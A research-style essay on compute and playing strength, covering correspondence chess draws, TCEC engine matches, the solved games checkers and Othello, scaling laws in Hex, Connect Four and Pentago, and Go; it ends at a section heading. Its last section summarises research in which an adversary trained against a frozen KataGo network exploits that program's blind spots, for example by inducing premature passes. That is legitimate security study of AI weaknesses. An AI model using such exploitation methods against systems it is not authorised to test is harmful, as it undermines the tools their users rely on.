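The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins came against Aleksandr Dronov, who died in December 2023 with those games unfinished. The ten players credited with those wins shared the title. The other six had already drawn with Dronov, so they finished half a point behind without losing a game.

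Under the rules that ICCF (2026) introduced in January, adjudicators generally decide a deceased player's unfinished games by analysing the positions. If they had judged Dronov's ten games drawn, all seventeen players would have tied for first place.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with fifteen players, because the organisers could not find seventeen who were qualified and willing. By August 2026 the players had finished about 57 of their 105 games (54%), all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

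World champions used to win far more games. The table combines Edwards's account with the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Years | Champion | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | Marjan Šemrl | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | 2 |
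| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten players | 1 each, against Dronov |

Edwards explains the change by pointing to his old correspondence games. He found serious errors in almost all of them when he checked them with modern engines. A champion of that period could win many games because opponents made mistakes that players now catch with engines before sending a move.

### What better hardware still buys

Edwards has two servers that can examine nearly 100 million positions a second. In a day, they could examine almost nine trillion, about half a million times the largest budget in Hippke's series of Stockfish matches. Doubling the compute already added only 14 Elo at the top of that series.

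Edwards thinks hardware matters, though he denies that the best computers decided the 32nd final. He says sanctions have prevented Russian players from getting high-performance computers, and gives this as the main reason Russia finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad. He thinks it also partly explains his own win against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian champion.

The evidence for this is mixed. Edwards won the 2017 game against Lobanov with an opening move he had prepared before the event. Three Russians were among the ten who shared the 33rd title, and none of them lost a game.

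Tansel Turgut, who played in the same final, had a reputation for powerful hardware. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) claimed without giving a source that Turgut had a machine with two server processors and 256 threads. Even if he did, his only win was the game that Dronov's death left unfinished.

Edwards dismisses the claim that anyone could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges those who make it to prove it. He says strong players spend a great deal of time making engines re-examine moves they have rejected. By his account, everyone in the 32nd final also had access to high-performance computing. The finals are therefore evidence that extra compute helps very little once both sides have a lot of it. They provide less evidence about how much compute a player needs to hold the draw.

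### Giving draws different values

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. Conventional tie-breaks can hardly separate players when there are so few wins. In November 2025, a tournament of thirteen strong players began on the ICCF server to test a different tie-break, devised by Venceslav Rutar.

Under Rutar's system, a win scores 5–0, a draw with equal material scores 2–2, and a draw with unequal material scores 3–1 in favor of the player with more. Rook-against-knight endings, for example, are usually drawn and would score 3–1. Rutar expects the system to increase the advantage of moving first, so that a 2–2 draw would be a success for Black. One reader objected that players would become more cautious, because giving up material for an attack could leave them with fewer points from a draw.

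If these points decided the result, a player could avoid defeat on the board in every game and still lose each one 3–1 on points. This scoring creates a different finite game, and nobody knows whether perfect play in it leads to 2–2 or to an advantage for White. More compute could become useful again until players came close to perfect play in the new game.

Players have suggested many other changes. In *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, Kaan lists proposals that include penalties for repeating positions, three-quarters of a point for stalemating the opponent, and removing one of White's pawns. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, replied that new rules on repetition and stalemate would greatly increase the number of decisive games, but that even a tenfold increase might leave them a tiny percentage of correspondence games.

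Another variant eliminates draws. Black may not castle kingside, but wins any game that would otherwise be drawn. Kaufman's early engine tests suggested that this variant was almost perfectly balanced. Without draws, however, one side must have a forced win from the start, and those engines were too weak to show which. Newer, stronger engines favour White.

### How the engine championship gets decisive games

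The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which has run since 2010, reduces draws by choosing openings that favour one side. In the final match, called the superfinal, each engine plays both sides of every opening.

*The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship*, Haworth and Hernandez's official report on the 2020 season, describes different opening books for different leagues. The lowest league started from openings of only four plies. The next league up used a combined book intended to reduce draws, and the top league had its own sixteen-ply openings. The organisers gave the top league the wrong book for its first games. Even excluding those games, they judged its draw rate slightly too high and promised a sharper book for the next season. Weaker engines make enough mistakes to produce wins from ordinary openings, but stronger engines need more difficult openings to do so.

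The table shows the results of seven superfinals, each of 100 games.

| Season | Dates | Winner and runner-up | Winner's wins | Draws | Winner's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2015 | Komodo, Stockfish | 9 | 89 | 2 |
| 14 | 2018–2019 | Stockfish, Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 19 | 2020 | Stockfish, Leela | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| 25 | 2023 | Stockfish, Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 27 | 2024–2025 | Stockfish, Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
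| 28 | 2025 | Stockfish, Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 | 2026 | Stockfish, Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The number of draws fell from 89 to 36 while the engines became much stronger. Over the same years, correspondence players, who could choose their own openings, almost stopped winning. The draw rate between two strong players therefore depends heavily on the starting position. TCEC's shorter cup matches have a smaller share of decisive games than its recent superfinals. In the cup final of November 2026, for example, Stockfish and Leela drew 15 of their 24 games.

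The extra wins don't all go to the stronger engine. Between seasons 8 and 29, decisive games rose almost sixfold, from 11 to 64, while the winner's margin rose from 7 wins to 18. In season 25, which had 50 decisive games, the two engines finished only four wins apart.

Grandmaster Matthew Sadler's *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* (2021) shows how this happens. Stockfish and Leela each won easily with White in an offbeat French Defence, and again in a dubious Dutch Defence. In at least five openings, each engine won one game. All eighteen of Stockfish's wins came with White. The match was level after 51 games, but as the openings became more unbalanced, Stockfish won more of its favourable positions than Leela did and finished ahead by 18 wins to 9.

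In August 2025 the ICCF announced an unrated trial using opening books from TCEC. *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) credits the idea to Turgut and Gareth Yeo and says the format might eventually count towards titles. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), Harvey Williamson, who is taking part in an event with such openings, welcomed a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws".

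### What a win from a bad opening shows

A win from an unbalanced opening is evidence of greater strength only when considered with the other game of the pair, in which the players swap colors. If White has a forced win from the opening position, even a perfect player would lose as Black against correct play.

Suppose engine A beats engine B with White and then draws with Black from the same opening. If perfect play from that opening leads to a draw, B made a losing mistake in the first game. If White has a forced win, B missed it in the second game, when it had White. Either way, B made at least one mistake that changed a result. The same reasoning applies to any opening and any lost pair, so a player who makes no such mistakes scores at least one point from the two games.

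This gives a simple test of how close an engine is to perfect play. In the one-minute matches, Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time as Stockfish 17 and won 12% of their pairs from unbalanced openings and 2% from balanced ones. Stockfish 17 must have made a mistake that changed a result in every pair it lost. It probably made such mistakes in other pairs too, because two mistakes can cancel out and leave a pair tied.

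Two perfect engines would tie every pair of games, either by drawing both or by winning one each. Unbalanced openings can therefore produce decisive games between such engines, but they can't make the one with more compute win reliably.

### How strong is the case that chess is a draw?

The correspondence finals are the best evidence that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. In the 33rd final and the finished part of the 34th, nobody lost on the board in about 183 completed games. If those games were independent, the true rate of decisive games between such players would almost certainly be below 2%.

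But the games are far from independent. One participant in the forum thread on the 33rd final thought that every player checked moves with Stockfish before playing them, and another joked that seventeen versions of Stockfish were playing each other. If White had a forced win that Stockfish couldn't find, neither player would notice it, and the game would probably end in a draw. More games between such players would produce more draws without making such a win any easier to find.

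Engines have shared mistakes of this kind before. Edwards beat Lobanov with a bishop move on move 12 that engines rejected because it seemed to lose a piece. Days of analysis did not change their evaluation, and they found the win only when Edwards entered the moves up to a bishop sacrifice four moves later. Lobanov had often played this opening, and his computer had never shown the danger.

Top engines can also rate the same position very differently. In one game of the 2020 superfinal, Stockfish, playing Black in a King's Gambit, rated itself ahead by about a pawn and a half, while Leela rated the position nearly equal. A few moves later Stockfish's evaluation moved close to Leela's, and the game was a draw. In another King's Gambit line, both engines won with White, but in a separate match a version of Stockfish with a neural network drew the same opening with Black, so even openings that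 look lost may be draws.

The argument from blind spots has weakened as engines have improved. If chess were a forced win for White, stronger engines would probably find parts of the winning method, and White's results at the top would improve. Instead, decisive games have almost disappeared from the championship. Edwards wrote in 2023 that neural-network engines had changed everything, and that slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns might be the main remaining hope of winning.

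Edwards tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He had a four-step plan to make Black advance a pawn, and the first step took dozens of moves. He believed he could complete the next step, but not within the fifty moves the rules allow without a capture or pawn move. He changed plans, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. If Edwards was right about the position, the fifty-move rule may turn some wins into draws.

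Among much weaker engines, draws also become more common as strength increases. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,400 games in which Stockfish 15.1 played itself at three reduced strengths, with ten milliseconds per move. The draw rate rose from 1.1% at the lowest setting to 12.8% at the middle one and 16.2% at the highest. This is consistent with chess being a draw, but these settings are too weak to provide much evidence about play at the top level.

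Long runs of draws are weaker evidence that the players are close to perfect, because small errors in a level position rarely change the result. Newer versions of Stockfish keep beating older ones, even though most of their games from balanced openings are draws. Some engines also make clear errors in positions where endgame tables give the exact answer. In the lowest league of the 2020 championship, for example, one engine missed a forced mate 157 moves long.

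Chess is very probably a draw with perfect play, and a player with modern engines and days per move can nearly always hold a draw from the normal starting position. In faster games, or from difficult positions, even the best engines still make mistakes that a stronger opponent can exploit. The evidence that chess is a draw comes from games rather than proof, but researchers have proved that checkers is a draw.

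### Chinook and the rise of draws in checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. Its main opponent was Marion Tinsley, the world champion, who had lost only a handful of serious games since 1950. Tinsley won their 1992 match but lost two games. In their 1994 match, the first six games were draws before Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and Chinook became world champion by forfeit. It then played two matches against Don Lafferty, another of the best human players.

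| Opponent | Year | Chinook's wins | Draws | Chinook's losses | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinsley | 1992 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 85% |
| Tinsley (unfinished) | 1994 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Lafferty | 1994 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 90% |
| Lafferty | 1995 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 97% |

The games are too few to measure the trend precisely, and the opponents changed. But the players were drawing nearly every game more than a decade before anyone proved that checkers was a draw. They did so even though checkers organisers had already tried the same remedy as TCEC. By the 1930s, important American tournaments chose the first three moves by lot, because players drew too often when they chose their own.

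Chinook improved through deeper search and a growing database of endgames. By 1994 it could look up the result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion positions. Once a search reached one of these, Chinook no longer had to estimate which side was better. Faster hardware helped it search deep enough to reach them from earlier in the game.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

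Schaeffer and colleagues published their proof in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The researchers worked backwards from finished games to calculate the result of all positions with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in total. They also searched forwards from the start of the game until every line they needed reached a known result.

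"Checkers Is Solved" proves that the game is a draw without examining every one of its estimated 5 × 10^20 positions. To prove that the first player can avoid losing, the search needs to find only one good move at each of that player's turns, as long as it covers every possible reply. A second proof does the same for the other side, so neither player can force a win. The forward search needed only about 10^14 calculations because it could skip the alternatives once it found a good move.

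Someone who has the whole proof and the endgame database can look up a drawing move at every turn, so they cannot lose from the normal starting position. The calculation took eighteen years, but looking up a move takes very little computation.

The proof that checkers is a draw gives the value of the starting position, but not of every position that could arise. Its guarantee may therefore not cover a player who begins from an imposed opening, and some of those openings may be lost. The proof also doesn't show which drawing moves set traps, so a program that relies on it could draw games that an ordinary strong program would win. Training a neural network to play checkers gives no comparable guarantee, since some networks play worse as they get larger.

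The history of checkers supports the inference that chess is a draw with perfect play. Strong checkers players drew a rising share of their games against each other, and checkers was later proved to be a draw. Repeating the proof for chess is not feasible, because by Plaat's estimate chess has more than 10^26 times as many positions as Schaeffer's team counted in checkers.

### Othello is also a draw

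In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Hiroki Takizawa proved that perfect play leads to a draw, with 32 discs each.

Othello has roughly 10^28 positions, many more than checkers, but each move fills a square, so the game can't last more than 60 moves and the search becomes easier as the board fills. Takizawa adapted the program Edax and ran it on a large computer cluster. The proof includes results for about 1.5 billion positions with 36 squares empty. Like the checkers proof, it covers enough positions to prove that the starting position is a draw with perfect play, but not every position.

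In 1993 Joel Feinstein calculated that the second player can force a win by 20 discs to 16 in Othello on a six-by-six board. On the standard eight-by-eight board, with otherwise the same rules, perfect play ends in a draw.

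## Hex, Connect Four and Pentago: scaling laws for trained players

Nobody knows how far today's best chess engines are from perfect play. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, researchers can test players against perfect or nearly perfect opponents, and training takes so little compute that they can train hundreds of players from scratch. They can therefore track improvement from random moves to perfect or nearly perfect play. Most of these experiments vary training compute, whereas the chess matches varied search compute.

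### Why Hex suits the question

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain. When the board is full, exactly one player has such a chain, so draws can't occur and compress the ratings as they do in chess.

John Nash showed that the first player can force a win in Hex. If the second player had a winning method, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that method, since an extra stone never hurts. The argument doesn't identify the winning moves, which get harder to find as the board grows. An experimenter can make the game harder by using a larger board, without changing the rules.

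Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. A program called MoHex served as the perfect player, with its rating set at zero. For each amount of training compute, Jones looked at the rating of the strongest snapshot.

Between random and perfect play, playing strength rises by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute at every board size. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed to beat random play by about four and the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

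From 3×3 to 9×9, the training compute needed for perfect play rises about 118,000-fold, while the number of ways to fill the board's cells or leave them empty rises by a factor of about 10^34. Trained players can match a perfect opponent after seeing a tiny share of the possible positions. Perfect play here means scoring as well as MoHex in ordinary games, which doesn't rule out mistakes in positions that those games rarely reach.

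Under the sevenfold rule, the value of a compute advantage depends on the difficulty of the game. Suppose that perfect play on some board takes 1 unit of compute, and that one player has 10 units and the other has 1. Both play perfectly, and each scores 50%. One size up, perfect play takes 7 units, so the player with 10 can use only 7 of them and scores 92%. Two sizes up, it takes 49 units, so both players can use all their compute, and the one with 10 units scores 95%. On a large enough board, neither can do better than random play, and the score returns to 50%.

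### A contest of random numbers

Jones summed up the slope by saying that a player needs about twice the opponent's compute to win two games in three. A toy game in which each side draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, gives exactly this result. A player with compute C1 beats an opponent with compute C2 with probability C1/(C1 + C2), which is 2/3 when C1 is twice C2.

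The numbers can come from a bell curve or any other continuous distribution, because only their order matters. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved the same result for ratings in *When Agents Slow Down*. The best of n independent attempts leads the best of m by 400 × log10(n/m) Elo, so ten times the compute adds exactly 400 Elo, and k is 1.

Jones measured a steeper slope than the toy game's, with k at 1.25, and the difference matters most to the weaker player. A player with a hundredth of its opponent's compute wins 1% of the time in the toy game but only 0.3% at the measured slope.

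*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains such formulas with a lottery analogy, which it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength, and a single draw picks the winner. In the toy game, each unit of compute gives a player one ticket. At the measured Hex slope, doubling compute multiplies a player's tickets by 2.4.

If real contests worked like the toy game, each side's chance of winning would equal its share of the total compute. A side with 1% of the compute would win one contest in a hundred, and no advantage would make victory certain. Forming an alliance would not change the allies' combined chance of winning. If three rivals held 50%, 25% and 25% of the compute and only one side could win, the two smaller rivals would have a combined 50% chance whether or not they pooled their resources. Pooling would raise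 their combined chance from 46% to 50% if k were 1.25, but lower it from 57% to 50% if k were 0.605, the historical figure for chess programs.

The toy game has no ceiling, but we can add one by assuming that one draw in a thousand hits the highest possible number and that equal numbers count as a tie. A player with ten times as many draws as the opponent still scores 91% with 100 draws against 10, but only 68% with 10,000 against 1,000 and 50% with 100,000 against 10,000. The score falls because the weaker player hits the maximum more often, reaching it in 63% of games with 1,000 draws.

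Extra compute can also lose its value without any ceiling. Liu and colleagues analyse a version in which each side commits to one randomly chosen approach, then uses all its compute on attempts within it. The quality of attempts follows a bell curve, so the best one improves very slowly as their number grows, and the difference between the two approaches eventually matters more than any fixed multiple of compute. As both sides' compute grows in the same proportion, the, better-resourced side's chance of winning falls towards 50%. If approaches vary in quality as much as the attempts within each one, a side with ten million attempts beats a side with one million only about 62% of the time.

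Liu and colleagues suggest that something similar happens to AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own. They gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per session on fourteen open-ended problems, such as scheduling jobs or speeding up code. At each budget, they rated the best solution so far against those from other sessions. Several agents at first gained more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens, but in the pooled results all four gained less than that at the largest budgets.

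A side stuck in one approach can use its compute to start again. On a shape-packing problem, three separate sessions sharing 100 million tokens rated 264 Elo above one long session and 355 above ten short ones, which presumably stopped before they had developed their approaches.

By contrast, the leading human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days gained more from later doublings of time than from earlier ones. However, the researchers chose these contestants by their final standing, which favours people who improved late.

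### Trading training for search

Jones also varied how much the trained Hex players searched during a game. A player trained with ten times as much compute as another could match its strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. This held until the search was down to a single position per move.

Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* describes a replication and extension of this experiment. Strength follows an S-shaped curve in both training compute and search compute, so the amount of search needed to match a given increase in training depends on where the player is on these curves. For weak players, ten times the training improves play as much as about 40 times the search. For strong players, 40 times the training improves play only as much as about 13 times the search, which is roughly five times the search for each tenfold increase in training. Larger networks couldn't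 close the last 500 Elo to perfect play without more search.

Epoch AI found that training compute and search compute could efficiently replace each other only over a range of about 40-fold, and that this range shrank to nothing at perfect play. A player with a thousandth of its opponent's training compute could not expect to make up the whole difference by searching more.

Within that range, training less and searching more can reduce total compute for a player who needs to win only a few games, because training takes a large amount of compute once, while search takes a small amount on every move. If searching for one move takes one unit of compute and training takes a million, cutting the training by a factor of ten saves 900,000 units, and searching fifteen times as much adds 14 units per move. The extra search would take about 64,000 moves, or more than 1,500 full games of 9×9 Hex, to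 use up the 900,000 units saved.

A larger network also needs more compute to evaluate each position during a game. When Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four players a fixed amount of compute per move, larger networks therefore searched fewer positions. Strength still rose with size among the smaller networks, but the trend broke beyond a certain size. That size was larger when players had more compute per move.

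The benefit of search doesn't depend on AlphaZero's training method. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that networks trained with a different method also played board games better when they searched more.

### Connect Four and Pentago

In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place stones on a six-by-six board, try to line up five, and end every turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The first player can force a win in both games, although weaker play can end in a draw. A player can choose from up to 288 moves each turn in Pentago, compared with up to seven in Connect Four, but Pentago games are shorter.

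Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players of many sizes, from 4 to 256 neurons per layer, and repeated each training run six times. They rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. The results for the two games were almost identical.

When networks trained long enough that compute was not a constraint, strength rose as the 0.88 power of the number of parameters in Connect Four and the 0.87 power in Pentago. A network ten times larger gains about 350 Elo and should score 88% against the smaller one. When training compute was limited and each budget went to a network of the best size, strength rose as the 0.55 power of compute in both games. Ten times the training compute then adds 220 Elo, which gives a score of 78% against the network trained with less.

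Together, the two laws show how to divide compute between network size and training length. The strength a network of size N can reach grows as N^0.88, and the strength achievable with compute C grows as C^0.55. For both to grow at the same rate, N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. A player trained with ten times the compute should therefore use a network about four times as large, with the rest of the increase going to more training. Training should also stop well before the network stops improving, because using the same compute to train a larger network would produce a stronger player.

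In Connect Four, the range from the weakest fully trained player to the perfect solver was short, at almost 1,200 Elo. For Pentago, Neumann and Gros had to build a near-perfect opponent by giving their best player ten times as much search and using a four-terabyte database of solved positions to make all its moves in the first 17 plies perfect. Gains in strength tapered off among the largest networks as they approached this opponent's level.

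Chess experiments suggested that matches between similar programs might exaggerate the gain from compute. To check this, Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four players only against versions of the solver that made random errors at different rates. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

Neumann and Gros don't know why training compute increased playing strength so much less in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex. The difference may be due to the games themselves or to the networks, since Jones increased both the number of layers and their width, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

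### Training compute in other games

Neumann and Gros tried a third game, Oware, a West African game in which players move seeds between pits. Its exponent was only 0.37, but this estimate is uncertain because the largest networks failed to train properly.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two single-player video games: Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. To calculate Elo ratings, they ran every player through the same 1,024 test levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The players never faced each other, so none could exploit another's weaknesses.

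| Game | Elo gain per tenfold training compute | k | Expected score with 10× | Compute ratio for a 99% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 95% | 40 |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 80% | 2,100 |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 78% | 3,700 |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 | 78% | 4,200 |
| Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 78% | 4,200 |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 70% | 250,000 |

Hex is the outlier. Four of the other five games are close to the historical figure of 242 Elo for chess programs, although that figure is based on search speed and includes software improvements. In these games, a player with ten times the opponent's compute wins most contests, but needs thousands of times as much to be nearly certain of winning. A ratio that large is hardly possible in Connect Four, because the stronger player would reach the ceiling first unless the opponent was very weak.

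Backgammon players roll dice, so even a clearly better player loses many games, and an advantage is harder to see in a single game. *PureTD* (2026) used ten million games for each match-up to compare networks of different sizes.

### Why the gains are so regular

Chess engines gain strength by looking further ahead, but the players in these experiments all searched about the same number of positions per move. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* proposes that their steady improvement comes from how often different positions occur. Suppose players choose at random among b moves at every turn. After d turns there are b^d possible positions, and each occurs in one game out of b^d. The nth most common position therefore occurs roughly 1/n as often as the most common one. This pattern, called Zipf's law, also describes how often words occur in a language.

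Games between trained players follow the law closely, with frequency falling in inverse proportion to n raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.0. Larger networks make smaller errors. The networks judge common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search.

With frequencies of 1/n, the positions ranked from 100 to 1,000 occur about as often in total as those ranked from 1,000 to 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of positions a network handles well therefore adds a similar share of the positions it meets, which would help explain why each tenfold increase in resources adds a similar amount of strength. The match isn't exact, because accuracy declines gradually as positions become rarer instead of dropping sharply at a certain rank. But when the researchers changed how randomly the Connect Four players chose their moves, the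 frequency pattern and the exponent for network size changed together.

If this explanation is right, trained players are weakest in rare positions, which ordinary games between similar players hardly test. An opponent that steers towards such positions could do much better than its rating predicts.

### How far the laws can be extrapolated

In Hex, results from small boards predicted those on larger boards well, and the errors shrank as Jones included more board sizes. By the sevenfold rule, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute as on a 9×9 board, though nobody has confirmed that the rule holds on boards that large.

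To test whether their laws extrapolate to more compute, Zheng and colleagues fitted them to training runs of up to 10^17 arithmetic operations, then trained players with ten and a hundred times that many. At ten times, the prediction was 41 Elo too high for Starpilot and 45 too low for Craftax. At a hundred times, it was about 80 Elo too high for both, which put the predicted win rate off by 11 percentage points.

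With the network sizes the laws recommended, the last tenfold increase added about 210 Elo in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, compared with predictions of 241 and 224. The Craftax curve may be starting to flatten. Zheng and colleagues also found that a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one on part of that curve, and they doubt that a single law covers every game.

The best way to divide a training budget varies too. In Starpilot and Craftax, the ideal network size grew only as about the 0.44 power of compute, so most of each increase should go to longer training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which covers chess networks trained over a thousandfold range of compute, supports Neumann and Gros's finding that network size should grow faster than the amount of training data. A player that divides its budget by the wrong rule will waste part of its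 advantage. When Braun trained a larger version of a chess network, it only matched the smaller one's strength.

The value of extra strength also depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a player's chance of beating a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, so a player with less compute will eventually do almost as well against that opponent as one with more, if its compute keeps growing. For example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. But the gap in strength between the player with more compute and the one with less can still keep growing, as long as neither is near the maximum possible strength, and that gap decides the games they play against each other.

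Neumann and Gros trained only small networks, but they extended their scaling law to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. If the law holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger players with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. Both programs improved very little late in training, which fits this prediction. The law may not hold, however, because Go and chess are much larger games than the ones Neumann and Gros studied, and DeepMind used a different type of network. Smaller networks also choose moves faster, which is an advantage in matches with a time limit.

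## Go: strength that grows with compute, and cheaper opponents that still win

Go programs get stronger with more compute, and a program that searches ten times as many positions as an otherwise identical copy should win nearly every game. But in 2023 researchers described a program that beat one of the world's best Go programs in more than 90% of games, even though the new program lost to human beginners. Training it took about a seventh of the compute used to train the program it beat.

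In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Komi usually includes a half point, which rules out ties, so a player's expected score equals its chance of winning.

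### What more compute buys

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute adds 246 Elo in Go, almost the same as in chess. They compiled 104 results of Go programs against human players since 1990 and worked out each program's rating from its opponent's rank and any handicap. The compute exponent k is about 0.615, so a program with ten times its opponent's compute should win 80% of games. Winning 99% would take about 1,800 times the opponent's compute.

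Playing strength is much less closely related to compute in Go than in chess. Compute accounts for 49% of the variation in the ratings of Go programs, compared with 88% for chess programs, and a typical Go program's rating is almost 400 Elo away from what its compute would predict. Some of the largest gains came from new methods. In 2006, for example, Monte Carlo tree search brought programs to the level of a strong amateur on a small 9×9 board.

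The gains are larger when the program stays the same and only the amount of search changes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its network's first choice without searching, close to that of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. With its full search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,135, according to Thompson and colleagues. Taken literally, the gap of 2,080 Elo means that the version without search would win about one game in 160,000 against the full version.

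Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength of KataGo, a free program that David Wu created in 2019 and volunteers have helped train. On their scale, the world's top human player had 3,845 points. Without search, KataGo's strongest network in 2022 rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits per move it rated 3,063, which would put it among the world's top 500 players. It overtook the best humans at around 128 visits and reached 4,500 at 512.

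The table shows what several programs gained from extra search, using these estimates and older ratings that Wang and colleagues collected.

| Program | Visits per move | Elo gained | Elo per tenfold search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, an older program | 10,000 to 100,000 | 638 | 638 |
| A copy of AlphaZero | 800 to 16,000 | 1,040 | 799 |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 796 |
| KataGo, 2019 network | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 (extrapolated) | 491 |

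At these rates, a program with ten times the search would win 94% to 99% of its games against an otherwise identical copy. In chess, Stockfish with eight times as much time won only 56% of its games against itself, because most of the rest were draws. The KataGo figures come from games between KataGo networks, so they may overstate the gain against unrelated opponents.

KataGo's rating on the human scale is less certain than these gains because it depends on a chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 games against four leading professionals, and assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. They then compared ELF OpenGo with an early KataGo network, and that network with the newest one. Each step relies on results being transitive.

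Go programs probably still fall well short of perfect play. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the largest board with a proven result is 5×5, or possibly 5×6. When he used KataGo to analyse the 9×9 game, it kept finding refutations of its own moves. He trained a special network for that board for a few months, but in many side variations it still gives one player about a 70% chance of winning. In a solved game with no ties, the chance would always be 0% or 100%.

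### Training against a frozen opponent

The best Go programs still make mistakes, so an opponent might beat them by learning what those mistakes are. Wang and colleagues set out to train such an opponent for KataGo. They call it the adversary and KataGo the victim.

KataGo learned by self-play, so both sides of every training game improved together. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

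The adversary also searched differently from ordinary tree search, which assumes that the opponent will choose moves that look good to the searcher. When the adversary's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it ran KataGo's network and followed a move the network suggested. This let it find plans that would fail against a sensible reply but work against the reply KataGo was likely to choose.

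This method requires grey-box access. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much access.

An adversary that starts with random moves would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained theirs against an early, weak version of KataGo that did no search. Once the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it to a later version. When it could beat the newest version playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

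Training the first adversary took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and KataGo passed when it appeared to be far ahead but would lose under the scoring rules it was trained to use. The trick stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move, and a simple rule against early passes also defeated it completely.

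Wang and colleagues then added that rule to KataGo and trained a second adversary. Its training used 14% as much compute as KataGo's but less than 2% as many games, because each game against an opponent that searches takes more compute. In its matches, the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| Victim | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
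| Standard KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Standard KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Standard KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In the last match, KataGo made about 17,000 times as many visits per move as the adversary. These results also show that KataGo was far from perfect, because a perfect player would win at least half its games against any opponent when alternating colours.

Timbers and colleagues independently used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero. The resulting opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did no search and 65% when it used 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues. Estimates of AlphaZero's strength with 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly better than any human.

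### Why one rating cannot describe the adversary

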